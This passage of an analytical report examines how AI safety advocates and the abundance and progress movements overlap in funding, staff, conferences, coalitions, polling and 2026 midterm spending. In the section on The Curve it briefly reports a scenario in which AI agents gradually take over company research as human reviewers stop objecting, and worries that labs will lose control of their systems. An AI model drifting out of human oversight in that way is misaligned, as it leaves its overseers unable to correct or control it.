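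The largest shared donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began mainly as a way to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures, and it now advises other rich donors too. It directed more than $4 billion between 2014 and the name change (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, a record.

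In March 2025 Open Philanthropy set up the Abundance and Growth Fund, which will spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures promised $60 million and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison also contributed, but *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) doesn't give his share. The money goes to housing campaigns, science funding reform, clean energy, faster clinical trials, and the progress studies and abundance movements themselves. The same donors had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million to innovation policy since 2021.

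Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety, according to the head of its AI and biosecurity grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
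| Abundance and growth | Smaller grants, before the fund | At least $40 million a year on average | At least $40 million a year on average |

AI safety is therefore getting up to 25 times as much as abundance this year. A single $160 million grant for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is larger than the minimum the abundance fund has promised over three years. The Institute for Progress's estimate of about $100 million a year for all AI safety research is well out of date. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, although that figure includes security and training.

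The two budgets have separate justifications. Berger and Reid make an economic case for the abundance fund, citing an estimate that each dollar spent on research and development returns $14.40 to society. They blame regulation and slow institutions for the scarcity of homes, energy and new ideas, and they never mention AI. The AI budget is growing because many experts, including the head of those grants, now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. That official thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took longer. Both budgets would therefore probably continue if AI developed faster or slower than expected, but these reasons don't require the same donor to fund both.

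A shared funder is weak evidence of agreement. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, but that doesn't mean vaccine charities and chicken welfare campaigners have a joint agenda.

The money does pay for evidence that people on both sides use. Epoch AI, whose tests the Institute for Progress cited as a reason to doubt that AI progress had sped up, is getting $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, is in line for more than $70 million over two years. The same funder supported Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk, and it employs Clancy, who built the model of dangerous science. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and several of them are awkward for one movement or the other, but reports from grantees will not reassure a sceptic who thinks the funder has overrated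 the danger.

More donors may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed a boom in Silicon Valley philanthropy with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, The Next Web reports, and Berger has had to explain that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Much of the new money will presumably come from people who got rich from AI. It fails the stability test because if AI stalls, their fortunes will shrink, and safety groups that hired staff relying on their donations will have to shrink too.

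### Who pays for the Institute for Progress

Both movements funded the Institute for Progress from the beginning. By July 2022 it had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $480,000 from the Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation for work on humanity's long-term future, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*. Bankman-Fried also gave separately, as did Patrick Collison, his brother John, and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that Cowen runs. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried were the best-known effective altruist donors of the time, and Patrick Collison and Cowen wrote the 2019 essay that named progress studies. Much of this funding depended on a few people, and Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022.

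The links have since become closer, and two people from the Institute, a small think tank, are now in charge of the main shared budget. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute, left in July 2026 to run Coefficient Giving's public policy work. He now oversees both its grants on American AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Coefficient Giving notes that Clancy, who runs the abundance fund under him, also used to work at the Institute.

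Watney combines the jobs because "good outcomes are correlated". He argues that whatever people want from AI, housing, energy or science policy, they need wiser and more capable institutions to get it. This is a strong short argument for a joint agenda, and it explains why proposals for a bigger testing agency appeal to both sides. But it doesn't cover what the institutions should decide, and a well-staffed CAISI could help a president either slow AI or speed it up.

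Watney's move also makes it harder to judge how widely people agree. The Institute may share many positions with AI risk advocates because its early donors did, or those donors may have picked it because it already held those positions. An outsider can't easily tell which. Its plans for data centre zones and quicker grid connections suggest some independence, since a donor worried mainly about AI probably wouldn't have asked for them. Watney is now recruiting a team to fund new AI policy groups. If those groups end up agreeing with the Institute, their agreement won't be independent evidence of a wider consensus.

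### Where the two movements meet

Coefficient Giving gave Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute $100,000 for its 2025 Progress Conference, where AI was one of four themes alongside policy, longevity and manufacturing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute*. By 2026 the conference had a track on AI and robotics. The Abundance conference in Washington, first held in 2024, draws more people who work on legislation than the Progress Conference does, and the host of its 2025 meeting wanted the movement to stay out of AI altogether. Fifteen organisations co-hosted that meeting, and avoiding the subject was presumably easier than getting them all to agree on it.

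AI risk advocates fit in better at The Curve, an annual gathering in Berkeley of a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. The writer Eli Pariser attended in October 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser 2026), he describes a mood that was warm on the surface, with fear "bordering on panic" underneath. One company leader said the July break-in had substantially increased his worry that the companies would lose control of their systems.

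A panel there started from a scenario in which AI agents write most of the companies' code in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year, and set the research agenda by the end of it. In this scenario nobody decides to hand over control, but reviewers stop saying no. Most of the people Pariser talked to seemed to believe this timetable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre on technology policy, was more cautious and thought it might take five to ten years to get what she called "minimum viable superintelligence", meaning AI that works alone for long periods, keeps learning, and hands tasks to copies of itself. She didn't think this would need any extraordinary breakthrough.

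An employee of one major AI company told Pariser that all the companies had a plan for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but none had a reasonable plan after that. If this is right, much of the two movements' shared agenda is too slow. New power lines take about ten years to build and vaccine factories take several. Even setting up the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would take longer than 14 months. Of the items both sides like, only incident reports, more CAISI staff and some of the cyber defence work could make much difference in that time.

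But people who go to The Curve are more worried about AI than most, and Pariser says he saw only a small part of the conference. Much of it ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. Pariser writes that pacing has become a much more mainstream position, but readers can't tell whether its supporters include anyone from progress studies.

### Techno-panic and its critics

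No conference could commit the abundance movement to a position on AI. Teles compares the movement to the Catholic Church, which has found room for both liberation theology and Opus Dei. The movement spreads by attaching itself to beliefs people already hold, so its supporters' positions on AI will vary with those beliefs.

Two of his left-wing varieties show how far apart those positions could be. Supporters of "Red Plenty" want the state to build nuclear plants and housing with union labour. Teles suggests that AI might solve an old problem of planned economies for them by working out what citizens want and matching it to what the government can supply. "Cascadian" supporters, whom he names after the Pacific Northwest, want to rebuild cities and the power grid around clean energy very quickly and leave fossil fuels in the ground. They would presumably oppose a data centre that runs on gas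 turbines. These differences already produce rival candidates. Teles mentions that Saikat Chakrabarti, an admirer of France's postwar planning, ran against Wiener for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress.

The quarrel over catastrophic risk became louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned. He thought there was a real chance that AI able to improve itself would cause human extinction. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, a prominent advocate of building more homes, was unimpressed by the news at first, because he had been talking to people with that fear since 2021 and knew that many of them worked at AI companies. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) explains that he changed his mind because most people assume that anyone who really thought AI was dangerous wouldn't be building it, and Coxon's resignation fit that expectation.

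Yglesias also asked sceptics to argue about the danger itself and to stop pointing out that the people who worry about it are weird. He granted that anybody who devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago had to be eccentric, but wrote that many of them have since shown a lot of foresight.

A week later, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to people on the left and right who dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, had already introduced a bill for such a ban.

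Aversion to disruption may well explain some of the support for a ban. It doesn't explain Yglesias's position well, because he has argued for growth for years and wants to prevent "a reckless sprint" to self-improving AI, which doesn't require banning superintelligence permanently. Pethokoukis has a stronger argument when he worries about gatekeepers. Abundance supporters of every kind dislike rules that protect incumbents, and rules that only the largest AI companies can afford to follow might do that. Someone who believes in building more of nearly everything can side with either man, depending on whether they think AI is an exception, and the theory of abundance doesn't settle whether it is.

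### The Pro-Human alliance

AI risk advocates have other possible allies, many of whom have no interest in faster science or cheaper power. On 4 March 2026 a coalition of unions, religious groups, conservative commentators and left-wing campaigners published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it had ratified at a meeting in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe, announced the declaration.

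The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, which Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists:

- keeping humans in charge;
- avoiding concentration of power;
- protecting the human experience;
- human agency and liberty;
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies.

The more specific demands include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause certain serious harms.

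The supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and former national security adviser Susan Rice signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio had also signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, so the alliance extends beyond a single statement.

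Members joined for different reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. The unions want to protect jobs, as Dean Ball expected.

For AI risk advocates who want a halt, unions and churches are better allies than progress reformers. They have members in every congressional district, and most of those members would lose nothing they value if companies built superintelligence ten years later, or never. Progress reformers won't support a halt on any terms they are likely to be offered. They are more useful to people who want to pace AI development based on tests and verification, because they know how to draft a budget for CAISI and whom to contact about it.

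The populist alliance is large, but its most popular demands concern products, such as chatbots that befriend children, while some of the worst dangers could arise from systems that a company uses only for its own research and never sells. A country could pass strict chatbot laws and still have no rules about automated AI research. Progress reformers have at least considered this problem, though the Institute for Progress would leave the guidelines voluntary.

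AI risk advocates can keep both sets of allies until a bill makes them choose. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, which Public Citizen opposed, nearly did. Allying with people who talk about transhumanist projects also has a longer-term drawback. It would not reassure Crawford, who already worries about public hostility to technology, and Collier's warning about the fear of nuclear power applies here too.

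### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll on the principles. The most popular, "Humanity must remain in control of AI", had 83% support. The second, that companies must not exploit children or harm their wellbeing through emotional attachment to AI, had 77%. Hardin does not give the sample size, dates or answer options.

The first result wouldn't be very informative even with a perfect sample, because almost anyone can agree that humanity should stay in control, including people who think it will do so without new laws. The question mentions no trade-off. A harder one would ask whether the government should hold back a new model for three months of safety tests if that delayed new medicines by three months. The conflicting polls on data centres show how much wording matters.

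Polls on separate issues also can't show that the same people want both halves of a joint agenda. Suppose, for illustration, that 83% want humans in control of AI and 60% want it to be easier to build homes. The share who want both could be anything from

83% + 60% − 100% = 43%

up to 60%. Somebody would have to ask the same people both questions to find out, and then ask whether either issue would change their vote. Most people hold plenty of opinions that they never vote on.

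Support for abundance is easier to see in what politicians do. Berger and Reid cite New York's "City of Yes", the city's largest zoning reform since 1961, which planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. They also note that Kamala Harris campaigned on cutting red tape for housing, while Trump's energy secretary wanted fewer rules for nuclear power. But they warn that politics can change quickly, and give this as one reason for committing the fund's money for only three years.

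### Money in the 2026 midterms

The accelerationists had the most money at the start. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI, with more than $100 million from Andreessen's venture capital firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, a campaign committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

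Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and was in trouble, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. The group and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left in the bank and could account for about half the money they had started with. Brockman's withdrawal may explain much of the rest.

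| Group | Position on AI | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most regulation | $28.4 million spent |
| Public First, which Anthropic backs | For safety rules | Another $3 million for a super PAC supporting Wiener |
| Tomorrow Together | For safety rules | $4 million of spending announced |
| Guardrails Alliance | For safety rules | $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |

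Hashim writes that the safety side was willing to outspend Leading the Future, but the sums in the table don't show that it did. They total $8.2 million, exactly what Leading the Future spent on a single race. They leave out earlier spending, so the real total is higher, though it isn't clear by how much. Hashim and Irwin's newsletter, *Transformer*, is also not a neutral source, since it says its reporting helped provoke the protests at OpenAI.

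That single race was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's frontier AI law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It is hard to infer a donor's beliefs from donations like these.

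Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. *Transformer* judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well. These results are weak evidence of influence, because a group that backs ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect nine or ten victories without changing any votes. Much of Leading the Future's late spending also went to races that weren't close, so its wins are weak evidence too.

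*Transformer* also found that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which fits Pethokoukis's September forecast that affordability would be the bigger issue. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties did campaign on AI, but they focused on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Pro-Human coalition has similar concerns. A few candidates went further. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligent AI and AI that improves itself, and called the issue "the existential crisis of our time". The Future of Life Institute had been running advertisements in Michigan and four other states in a campaign worth up to $8 million, though there is no way to know whether they influenced him or his voters.

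None of the groups in the table campaigned for a joint agenda. The closest case was the money for Wiener, which came from AI safety donors because of his record on AI. His housing laws were at most an added attraction.

The new Congress meets in January. In *Transformer*'s view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. On 3 December, the old Congress gave progress reformers the permitting law they had wanted for years. They got it without giving AI risk advocates anything in return, so they have less reason to bargain now than they had a month ago.
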